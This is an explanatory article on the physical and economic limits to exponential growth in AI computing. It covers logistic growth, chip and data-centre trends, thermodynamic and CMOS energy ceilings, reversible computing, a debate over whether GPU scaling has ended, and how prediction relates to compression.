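# Physical limits on exponential growth in AI: compression, data transfer, resource access and energy

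## What makes exponential growth stop?

Artificial intelligence has advanced largely because its developers keep using more computing chips, more electricity to run them, and more text and other data to train on. In recent years these quantities have grown exponentially, meaning that each has multiplied by roughly the same factor in every equal period of time. This growth must eventually end, because a body of data holds only so much information, signals can't travel faster than light, factories can make only so many chips a month, and computing takes energy, which is in limited supply. The useful questions are which limit will end the growth, how far off that limit is, and whether growth will stop there or only slow down. Some limits follow from the laws of physics, while others depend on how today's chips, software and supply chains work, and companies spend heavily to raise the latter.

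A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training: the model predicts the next token, a piece of text about four or five characters long in English, and a program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Inference means running the finished model to produce output.

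Training and inference both consist of huge numbers of additions and multiplications. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chip speeds are usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI's growth, rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the low-precision 8-bit numbers that suit AI work. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rated speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to do this, and 100,000 H100s would need about a month. It would take somewhat longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

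### From doubling to levelling off

Bacteria are the standard example of exponential growth, and a convenient one, since the whole story fits into a day. Under ideal conditions in rich broth, *E. coli* doubles about every 20 minutes and may pass a billion cells per millilitre overnight, according to *Metabolic profiling of bacteria with the application of polypyrrole-MOF SPME fibers*, a laboratory study of the molecules that bacteria give off. In symbols, if N is the number of cells and r the growth rate, then

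dN/dt = rN

The more cells there are, the more new ones appear per hour. The number of cells at time t is N(t) = N₀eʳᵗ, where N₀ is the starting number and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is (ln 2)/r, or about 0.69/r, so a doubling time of 20 minutes corresponds to an r of about 2.1 per hour.

If 1,000 *E. coli* cells in a millilitre of broth double every 20 minutes, there are about a billion after 6 hours and 40 minutes. Another 6 hours and 40 minutes at the same rate would give 10¹⁵ cells, but a millilitre has room for only about 10¹², even packed solid. Long before the cells fill that space, they run short of food and their waste begins to poison them.

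The simplest repair is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 to describe populations:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the largest number of cells that the broth can support, and the expression in brackets is the fraction of that capacity still unused. If K is a billion, the bracket equals 0.99 at 10 million cells, and the culture grows at almost its full rate. At 500 million the rate has halved. At 990 million it has fallen to a hundredth, and N approaches K ever more slowly without reaching it. Biologists fit this equation to real cultures. *Impact of Iron Deficiency on the Growth and Bioelectrical Profile* applied a version of it to counts of live and dead *E. coli*, with r as the birth rate minus the death rate. But *Survival guide*, an article on how *E. coli* gets through hard times, describes a lag before growth starts and a die-off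 after it ends, and the logistic curve includes neither.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the equation as exponential growth, rN, minus a damping term, rN²/K, that starts very small and comes to dominate. The early part of the curve therefore depends very little on K, which makes it hard to forecast the slowdown from past data. The slowdown is gradual, since a logistic curve takes a little over six doubling times to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. That is about two hours for the bacteria and nearly five years for a quantity that doubles every nine months.

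### Why a distant ceiling buys little time

If something grows exponentially from N towards a ceiling K, the number of doublings left is

log₂(K/N)

The time exponential growth takes to reach a ceiling increases only logarithmically with the height of the ceiling. Raising the ceiling 1,000-fold adds about ten doublings, whatever the starting point. At one doubling every nine months, that is about seven and a half more years of growth.

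| Ceiling as a multiple of today's level | Doublings left | Years left, doubling every 9 months | Years left, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 20 | 15 | 11.6 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 22.4 | 17.4 |

The formula assumes a constant growth rate until the quantity reaches the ceiling, K. On a logistic curve the growth rate falls as the quantity approaches K, so at the time the formula gives, the quantity has reached only about half of K. The years in the table are therefore best read as the time until the ceiling's effect is obvious.

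*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) expresses the same arithmetic as t = k/r, where t is the time left, r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the remaining room, and applies it to energy. The paper estimates that the oceans hold more than twenty million times as much energy in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, as remains in all coal, oil, gas and uranium. If world energy demand grew at 15 percent a year, the recent pace of AI's own demand, the conventional fuels would last about 34 years by the paper's figures, and adding the deuterium would extend this to about 147. Cutting the growth rate to 3 percent would then extend it to 680, so slower growth would add far more time than the extra fuel. The 15 percent rate is only an illustration for the world as a whole, since AI used just 1.5 percent of the world's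 electricity in 2024.

### Ceilings, rate limits and rising costs

Exponential growth can't go on forever, but people who agree on this may have different obstacles in mind, and what happens afterwards depends on which obstacle stops the growth.

A ceiling is a limit on how large a quantity can become. The broth's K is one example, and growth flattens out as the quantity approaches it. In AI, the stock of human-written text is a ceiling on one kind of training data. Nachtrieb and Smith cite an estimate that developers could use up the effective part of that stock by 2032.

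A rate limit restricts how fast a quantity can grow, but not how large it can eventually become. For example, if a cell culture in a flask with unlimited space receives fresh broth at a constant rate, enough to feed 100 million new cells an hour, it grows exponentially until it uses the broth as fast as it arrives. After that, it grows linearly by 100 million cells an hour for as long as the supply continues, so going from one billion cells to two billion takes ten hours, and going from two billion to four billion takes twenty. If the rate of supply itself increases steadily, growth can be polynomial, meaning that it follows a fixed power of time. A civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light, for instance, could gather stars at most in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. Polynomial growth has no upper limit, but exponential growth always eventually overtakes it.

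Better AI helps to build better AI, and Ord thinks the time each round of this loop takes is particularly likely to matter as a rate limit. Designing better software around a model can take seconds, but a better training method can take months, and a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, can take decades. Each of these times probably has a minimum. Once loops reach that minimum, progress becomes linear if each loop adds a fixed amount. If each loop adds a fixed percentage, progress stays exponential, but the growth rate can no longer rise.

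Then there is rising cost, where each further unit of progress takes more effort than the one before. Economists have a standard model for this in research, which Ord takes over from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δLᵏA¹⁻ᵝ

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent k, which is unrelated to the k of Nachtrieb and Smith, is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, A then grows as time to the power 1/β, which is linear if β is 1 and the square root of time if β is 2. As Ord notes, A never stops growing in this model. It can even keep growing exponentially if the number of researchers does too. The obstacle is the cost of adding so many researchers, and AI developers face a similar obstacle with computing capacity.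 In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that if the leading developers came to use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computing power every year would require the industry to more than double its investment annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

These categories are hard to tell apart in practice, because a buyer usually experiences a rate limit as a higher price. In the first months of 2026, chip supply was tight and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent. Developers saw rising costs, but the cause was a shortage that more production could relieve, unlike the exhaustion of a finite resource.

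### What was growing in late 2026, and how fast

The broadest measure is the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter. Epoch AI found that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush after ChatGPT's release, it had grown roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only be a lull before the sales figures include Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

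That finding dates from October 2026. In January, Epoch AI had reported faster growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. The January figure is for the total stock of chips, including the surge of 2023, while the October figure is for additions to the stock and excludes the surge. If additions keep doubling every nine months, the stock will eventually do the same, because recent chips will always make up most of it. By the end of 2025, around 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold, three times the total a year earlier.

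The capacity of the largest single data centre also doubles about every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that this record has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, when the leading sites had a capacity of about 100,000 H100s. The estimate rests on ten data points. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates within their margins of error, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which correspond to doubling times of ten and five months. That range includes the nine-month doubling time for chip sales, and the nine months that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for the leading machines of earlier years, so the two-month difference is not strong evidence that the growth rates differ. Epoch AI also expects the record to stall, projecting no site meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, before the second half of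 2027. It then projects a return to trend as two sites more than three times that size open. Because the record depends on a few construction schedules, it can stay flat for a year even when no limit is near.

Power is growing more slowly than computation because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical capacity at one site doubles every ten months. Training runs have grown faster than either. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months, though companies have published little about their most recent runs.

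AI companies' computing power cannot grow faster than the world total indefinitely. In a simple example (You), OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, together hold 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow little faster than the chip industry.

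### Inputs and capability

These figures all measure inputs to AI, and its outputs can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power was therefore handling nearly twice as much work as a year before. How much a limit on FLOP restricts capability depends on how much capability each FLOP provides, which has been rising fast.

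The growth rate of capability is also much harder to measure, because capability has no natural unit. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and the same company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Calling the newer model 2.5 percent more capable would be meaningless. Ord makes the same point with chess, where computer players have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the usual rating scale. Their odds of winning have grown exponentially over the same period, because Elo is logarithmic and every 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten.

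Reliability is an even starker example. Suppose that successive versions of a system get 90, then 99, then 99.9 percent of their tasks right. The success rate levels off as it approaches 100 percent, but the average number of tasks per mistake grows tenfold with each version, from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

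## How much computation do the laws of physics allow, and how close are today's chips?

Thermodynamics and quantum mechanics limit what any computer can do, whatever it is made of. Thermodynamics sets the minimum heat a computer must give off when it erases information, and the maximum information a given amount of matter can hold. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer with a given amount of energy can carry out operations. Even the nearest of these limits is millions of times above the efficiency of the chips on sale in 2026. But commercial AI chips are made of transistors and metal wires, which have a much lower limit, probably a few hundred times above today's level.

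### Landauer's limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that a circuit must release heat when it resets a one-bit memory cell to 0 regardless of whether the cell held a 0 or a 1.

Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The fundamental laws of motion never lead two different starting points to the same end point, so the difference between the two cases must persist somewhere. If no other part of the computer records it, it passes into the random motion of nearby molecules. Physicists measure this kind of disorder by entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic states that a system might be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Going from two possible states to one lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At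 temperature T, that takes an amount of heat equal to T times the gain:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012, as Markov notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), a review of what such limits mean for engineers.

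The limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 4 kelvin could erase a bit while releasing one seventy-fifth as much heat as one at 300 kelvin. On Earth, cooling the computer doesn't by itself save energy. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, which brings the total energy per erased bit back up to the room-temperature limit.

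Only logical operations that lose information have to release heat, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must do so, but he was wrong. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information because the input can be worked out from the output. AND outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so it loses information when it outputs 0, which could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

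### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

A separate limit applies to speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least a time of πħ/2E to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one before, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most

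2E/πħ operations per second

or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. This joule is energy that the machine contains and can keep using, whereas the joule in Landauer's limit leaves as heat. Adding more logic gates doesn't raise the total. If a designer divides the energy among N gates, each gate gets 1/N of it and runs at 1/N of the speed.

Physics also limits memory. A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits, so the number of bits a piece of matter can store is at most its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2.

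Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applies both bounds to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram amounts to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To estimate the memory, Lloyd treats all this energy as radiation filling the litre. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and an entropy equivalent to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Each bit could flip more than 10¹⁹ times a second, or about 10¹⁰ times while light crossed the machine, so distant parts would have to work almost independently. Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would leave the total number of operations per second unchanged but cut the memory to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

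Lloyd compares the inside of this machine to a thermonuclear explosion. Cooling it would be the hardest engineering problem. Real computers make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the incorrect bit. Even at one error per 10¹⁰ operations, the computer would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd also considers a less extreme machine, made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons could flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, over 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it would have to compute almost without erasing bits. Moving data in and out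 would also be slow, since reading just 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits a second would take thousands of years.

### Why these limits say little about buildable machines

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Markov, Lloyd's bounds would allow this to continue for 150 years, and another set of cosmic bounds would allow 600. The semiconductor industry's roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20 years. Markov calls some fundamental limits "hopelessly loose". For example, if a chip has a billion gates and each erases a bit three billion times a second, the minimum power under Landauer's limit is about 9 milliwatts. Real chips of up to that size used between 0.1 and 100 watts.

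Most of the difference comes from things that the fundamental bounds leave out. Markov reports that wires, together with the repeaters that boost signals along them, used 30 to 60 percent of a chip's energy, and that 50 to 80 percent of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters. These omissions help explain why chips have fallen short of Lloyd's extrapolation from around 2000, which had computers reaching the scale of single atoms within two decades if progress kept its pace. On Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, the transistors are about 100 nanometres apart on average, or several hundred atoms.

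Limits can also turn out to be looser than they looked. According to optics textbooks, light can't form a spot much smaller than its wavelength. For the 193-nanometre lasers that chipmakers used for years, this implied a smallest feature of about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers nevertheless used those lasers for the generations of chips known as 45, 22 and 14 nanometres, by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. This got around the limit without changing the optics, because the limit had assumed that the stencil must look like the finished pattern.

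Markov does find one limit reasonably tight, the limit that signal speed places on parallel computing. If processors sit on a flat grid and signals travel at a finite speed, a signal can reach at most about t² processors in t time steps. Each processor can do at most t steps of work in that time, so no more than about t³ steps can contribute to the answer. A calculation that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs at least about T^(1/3) time steps on the grid, however many processors it has. For a calculation of 10¹⁸ steps, that is a million time steps. Stacking processors in three dimensions lowers the bound to T^(1/4), or about 30,000. These figures ignore constant factors, but moving data already takes a lot of time and energy in real chips.

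### Three ways a chip loses energy

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology, in which transistors represent bits by holding or releasing electric charge. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum number of FLOP such a chip could perform per joule. They considered 4-bit numbers because shorter numbers need less energy, and 4 bits is about the lowest precision that researchers have used to train language models. They then examined where a chip loses energy.

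Every time a transistor switches, it loses the energy that held its bit in place. This energy has to be well above Landauer's limit, or heat would too often flip the bit. The chance that thermal motion pushes a bit over a barrier of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half if E is only kT ln 2. Reducing that chance to one in 10¹⁵ takes a barrier about 50 times higher. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They estimate the number of switches per FLOP from an efficient 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch at each clock tick, so the minimum is about 30 switches. They set the maximum at 3,000 because chips also need control circuitry. Even the maximum is low by current standards, since the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per tick, though many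 of them serve other purposes. If switching were the only use of energy, these ranges would allow between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/J.

Wires lose energy as well, since a circuit must charge a wire to send a 1 and drain it to send a 0. The loss per FLOP is

C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. Shrinking transistors makes L smaller, but C has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre for well over a decade, so wires have taken a growing share of the energy. Voltage is the most tempting term because it enters as a square. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues consider 0.1 to 0.6 volts possible. Below that range, the difference between on and off becomes too faint for complex circuits. Multiplying out their most pessimistic and most optimistic values gives about 2 × 10¹³ and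 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

Transistors also leak a little current when idle. With older flat transistors, a chip the size of the H100 would leak 520 watts, most of the 700 watts the H100 draws. In the 2010s manufacturers moved to transistors with a raised fin, which cut the leakage to about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues leave it out of the final sum.

They drew random values from all these ranges and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP/J for the ceiling, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. Multiplying numbers that are four times as long takes about 16 times the circuitry, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J with 16-bit numbers, roughly 200 times less.

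The estimate is optimistic because it includes the short wires inside the arithmetic unit but leaves out moving data to and from separate memory chips. By the paper's figures, that movement takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, as much energy as 23,000 operations at the estimated efficiency ceiling. A chip could get near the ceiling only if it used each fetched bit tens of thousands of times, or if moving data to and from memory took far less energy.

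### How long a 200-fold gain would take

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which covers developments up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40 percent a year. Whole AI supercomputers have improved by about 34 percent a year. A 207-fold gain would take 16 years at 40 percent a year and 20 years at 30 percent, so the H100's successors would reach the ceiling between 2039 and 2043.

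Chips have improved since 2023. In Nvidia's GB200 system, each Blackwell chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, twice as many with 8-bit numbers and four times as many with 4-bit numbers. It draws up to about 1,200 watts.

| Chip and number format | FLOP/J | Improvement left | Years at 40% a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207-fold | 16 | 20 |
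| Blackwell, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹² | 140-fold | 15 | 19 |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 4.2 × 10¹² | 280-fold | 17 | 21 |
| Blackwell, 4-bit | 8.3 × 10¹² | 560-fold | 19 | 24 |

The remaining room for improvement depends on the number format because real chips don't follow the conversion rule that Ho and colleagues use. Halving the length of the numbers should cut the energy per multiplication to a quarter, but on Blackwell it only doubles the speed, because control circuits, wires and memory don't shrink as fast as the multiplier does. If designers can trim this overhead, the 4-bit row is the right one and a 560-fold improvement remains possible. Otherwise, the true ceiling is lower than 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

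Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, performs about 17 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit FLOP/s. If it draws around two kilowatts, it does three times as much computation per joule as the H100 did four years earlier, a gain of 32 percent a year. Efficiency could then rise about 140-fold more before reaching the ceiling. At that rate, chips would most likely reach it in the 2040s, though the fivefold uncertainty in the ceiling moves the date by five or six years either way.

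Total computing power wouldn't stop growing on that date. The computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold, so their power draw has to grow about 1.8-fold. Once efficiency stalls, power draw would have to grow the full 2.5-fold to keep the same pace.

### How far CMOS is from Landauer's limit

Comparing the two ceilings requires an assumption about how many bits a FLOP erases. Ten is a reasonable minimum for 4-bit numbers, since an operation that overwrites its two inputs already erases eight bits. At ten bits per FLOP, the room-temperature limit is 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, about 7,400 times the CMOS ceiling and four million times what Blackwell achieves. If a FLOP erases 100 bits, both ratios are ten times smaller.

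The factor of 7,400 is the product of three smaller factors. In the middle of the ranges that Ho and colleagues use, a switch needs about 60 times the energy of Landauer's limit to work reliably. A FLOP needs about 300 switches rather than the ten erasures in the idealised count, which is another factor of 30. The wires account for most of the remaining factor of four.

Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At an H100's rated 8-bit efficiency, that computation uses about 49 gigawatt-hours, which would cost an American factory about $5 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the CMOS ceiling, it would use about 120 megawatt-hours, or $12,000 of electricity. At Landauer's limit, it would use a few kilowatt-hours.

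### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could operate below it. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way. One suitable building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits as input and outputs three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost because those two are still in the output.

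Such a computer fills up with intermediate results that it can't erase. It can instead copy out the answer and then run the computation backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank state. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the machine needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results in the meantime.

Reversible logic saves little energy unless the circuits also move charge gradually. An ordinary chip charges a wire abruptly and then drains it to ground, turning all of the stored energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the supply. Its energy loss per operation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a circuit that runs ten times slower wastes about a tenth as much energy per operation. Ho and colleagues exclude such designs, so their ceiling doesn't apply to adiabatic circuits.

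At present prices, the slowness is a bigger obstacle than the physics. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. Slowing it down tenfold to cut its energy use by nine tenths would save $2,700 but lose nine tenths of the output of a $30,000 chip. The trade would look better if chips became much cheaper while electricity did not.

Engineers have built only small reversible and adiabatic circuits. Markov describes superconducting circuits that ran at 4 kelvin and dissipated less than Landauer's limit for that temperature, but didn't seem to scale to large sizes. In 2021 a team at Yokohama National University published a 4-bit adiabatic processor with more than 20,000 superconducting switches. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing produced a test chip in ordinary CMOS that recovers part of its switching energy for reuse. An H100 has 80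 billion transistors, so these circuits are far from competing with it.

### Are chips running out of improvements?

An estimate that puts the ceiling in the 2040s assumes that chips keep improving until then. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they have essentially stopped improving. He knows this hardware well from developing methods for running models with fewer bits per number. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do everything people can, will run into the physical limits of computation.

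A processor has to bring information together before it can combine it, and Dettmers says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. The effect is visible in a chip's caches, the small memories beside the arithmetic units. The largest caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because they are further away. As transistors shrink, the resources needed for arithmetic fall much faster than those needed to move data. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

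He concludes from this that graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that can each improve performance only once, including circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, faster stacked memory, and shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. His research suggests that going below 4 bits only replaces one drawback with another. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack would help until 2026 or 2027.

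Dettmers argues that steady gains in AI have always required exponentially growing resources, and that improving GPUs used to supply that growth at a roughly steady cost. In his view, without further GPU improvements the cost has to grow exponentially, which leaves "one, maybe two more years of scaling". He argues that this would also hold for a superintelligent machine, because it would be limited by the same memory technology and the same diminishing returns.

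Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego and leads work on low-level GPU software at the company Together AI, replied a week later. He accepts that the constraints are real but argues that today's systems are nowhere near them, according to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Large training runs use only about 20 percent of the FLOP/s that their chips are rated for, and inference often uses less than 10 percent. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the rest, and training with 4-bit numbers would bring further gains. Fu also calls existing models lagging indicators, because developers had trained them on older chips and clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest chips had hardly begun to contribute. He adds that models were already useful enough to help write GPU software, which is some of the hardest programming there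 is.

#### How the claims fared in 2026

GPUs are still improving, contrary to the claim that they have stopped. Epoch AI's hardware database showed leading AI chips becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Rubin is 3.3 times as fast as Blackwell when both use 8-bit numbers, so the speedup doesn't come from a shorter number format. Part of it comes from drawing more power, but if Rubin uses about two kilowatts, it still does twice as much work per joule as Blackwell.

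Dettmers's claim about one-off features is better supported. FLOP/J rose nearly sixfold from an H100 using 16-bit numbers to a Blackwell chip using 4-bit ones, but a factor of four came from the shorter numbers and only about 1.5 from a better chip. Even if 1-bit numbers worked perfectly, the length could be halved only twice more. Nvidia's GB300, a revision of the GB200, fits the pattern too. It is 50% faster with 4-bit numbers but no faster with 8-bit ones, probably because the designers gave up circuitry that handled other formats. The energy figures also support his claim about memory, because a chip near the CMOS ceiling would have to reuse each bit it fetched many times.

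Fu's figure of 20 percent matches at least one large run. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta's report that training its Llama 4 Behemoth model on 32,000 GPUs achieved 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about a fifth of an H100's rated speed in the 8-bit format that Meta used. But Meta had reported about 400 trillion for the previous generation, Llama 3, using 16-bit numbers, for which the rated speed is half as high. The shorter format therefore doubled the rated speed without increasing the speed Meta achieved. Some of the idle capacity Fu describes may be due to the memory problem Dettmers describes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), in which engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek describe training a model on 2,048 GPUs, supports both Fu and Dettmers. It identifies memory capacity and the links between chips as critical limits, and reports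 that designing the model around the hardware eased them.

Fu's gains would also run out. Utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so a run at 20 percent can improve at most fivefold, and 4-bit training might double that. Training computation has been growing about fivefold a year, so perfect utilisation would provide the equivalent of one year of growth. Inference has more room for improvement, and the evidence from 2026 supports Fu there. Figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* imply that each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

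In January, the two discussed their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast, and agreed on some points. Both think AI agents are already worth using, and that how widely useful AI becomes is what matters most in the end.

The one or two years that Dettmers gave end between December 2026 and December 2027. At the start of that period, Epoch AI's chip sales figures show no sign that scaling is stopping. Dettmers had also predicted a limit too early as a doctoral student, when he expected hard physical boundaries to stop progress within a couple of years, after perhaps another hundredfold gain.

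His point about cost has held up better. If chips still become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, increasing computing power 2.5-fold a year requires spending to grow about 1.9-fold, so roughly 70 percent of the growth, measured in doublings, comes from buying more chips. The leading AI supercomputers up to 2025 showed the same split. Spending at individual companies is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling every year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach about $640 billion two years later.

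## How far can information be compressed, and does that limit what a model can learn?

Even with unlimited chips, a model could learn only what its training data contains and keep only what fits in its parameters. Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides ways to measure both limits. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that the preceding text doesn't determine. In measurements so far, a parameter holds at most about four bits of information. Neither limit much affects how well a model can reason or write programs. The storage limit restricts how many obscure facts a model can hold in its parameters, though the model can look up the rest.

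### Entropy and the shortest possible code

Suppose that messages use only four letters, and that half of the letters are A, a quarter are B, and an eighth each are C and D. The plainest binary code spends two bits on every letter. A better one gives the common letters shorter codes:

| Letter | Probability | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
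| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No code in the table is the beginning of another, so a reader can split 0101100 into A, B, C, A without separators. The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Shannon's source coding theorem says that no lossless code can do better than this. The smallest possible average is the entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the letters and p is the probability of each. It comes to exactly 1.75 bits here. Real probabilities are seldom tidy powers of two, but a code that handles long blocks of letters together can get as close to H as its designer likes.

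The proof works by counting typical messages. A typical message of 1,000 letters has about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. Each such message has a probability of 2⁻¹⁷⁵⁰, so there must be about 2¹⁷⁵⁰ of them. Giving each its own label takes 1,750 bits, because fewer bits would provide too few labels.

### Why predicting text is the same task as compressing it

In general, better predictions give shorter codes. The code in the table works well only because its designer knew how common each letter was. Someone who wrongly believed all four letters were equally common would use two bits for each, which is a quarter of a bit more than necessary on average.

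A language model makes predictions of this kind, assigning a probability to every possible next token. A method called arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a compressed file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps only the part belonging to the token that comes next. Then it divides that part in the same way for the following token. If the model gave the first three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining interval is 1/64 wide, and about six bits are enough to locate it. A decoder running the same model makes the same divisions and so recovers the text. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) explain in *Information Capacity* that, rounding errors aside, the file for a whole text is at most two bits longer than the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model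 gave each token.

Training minimises the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. This is the same sum divided by the number of tokens, so lowering the loss makes the compressed training text smaller. That size doesn't include the model, which the decoder also needs.

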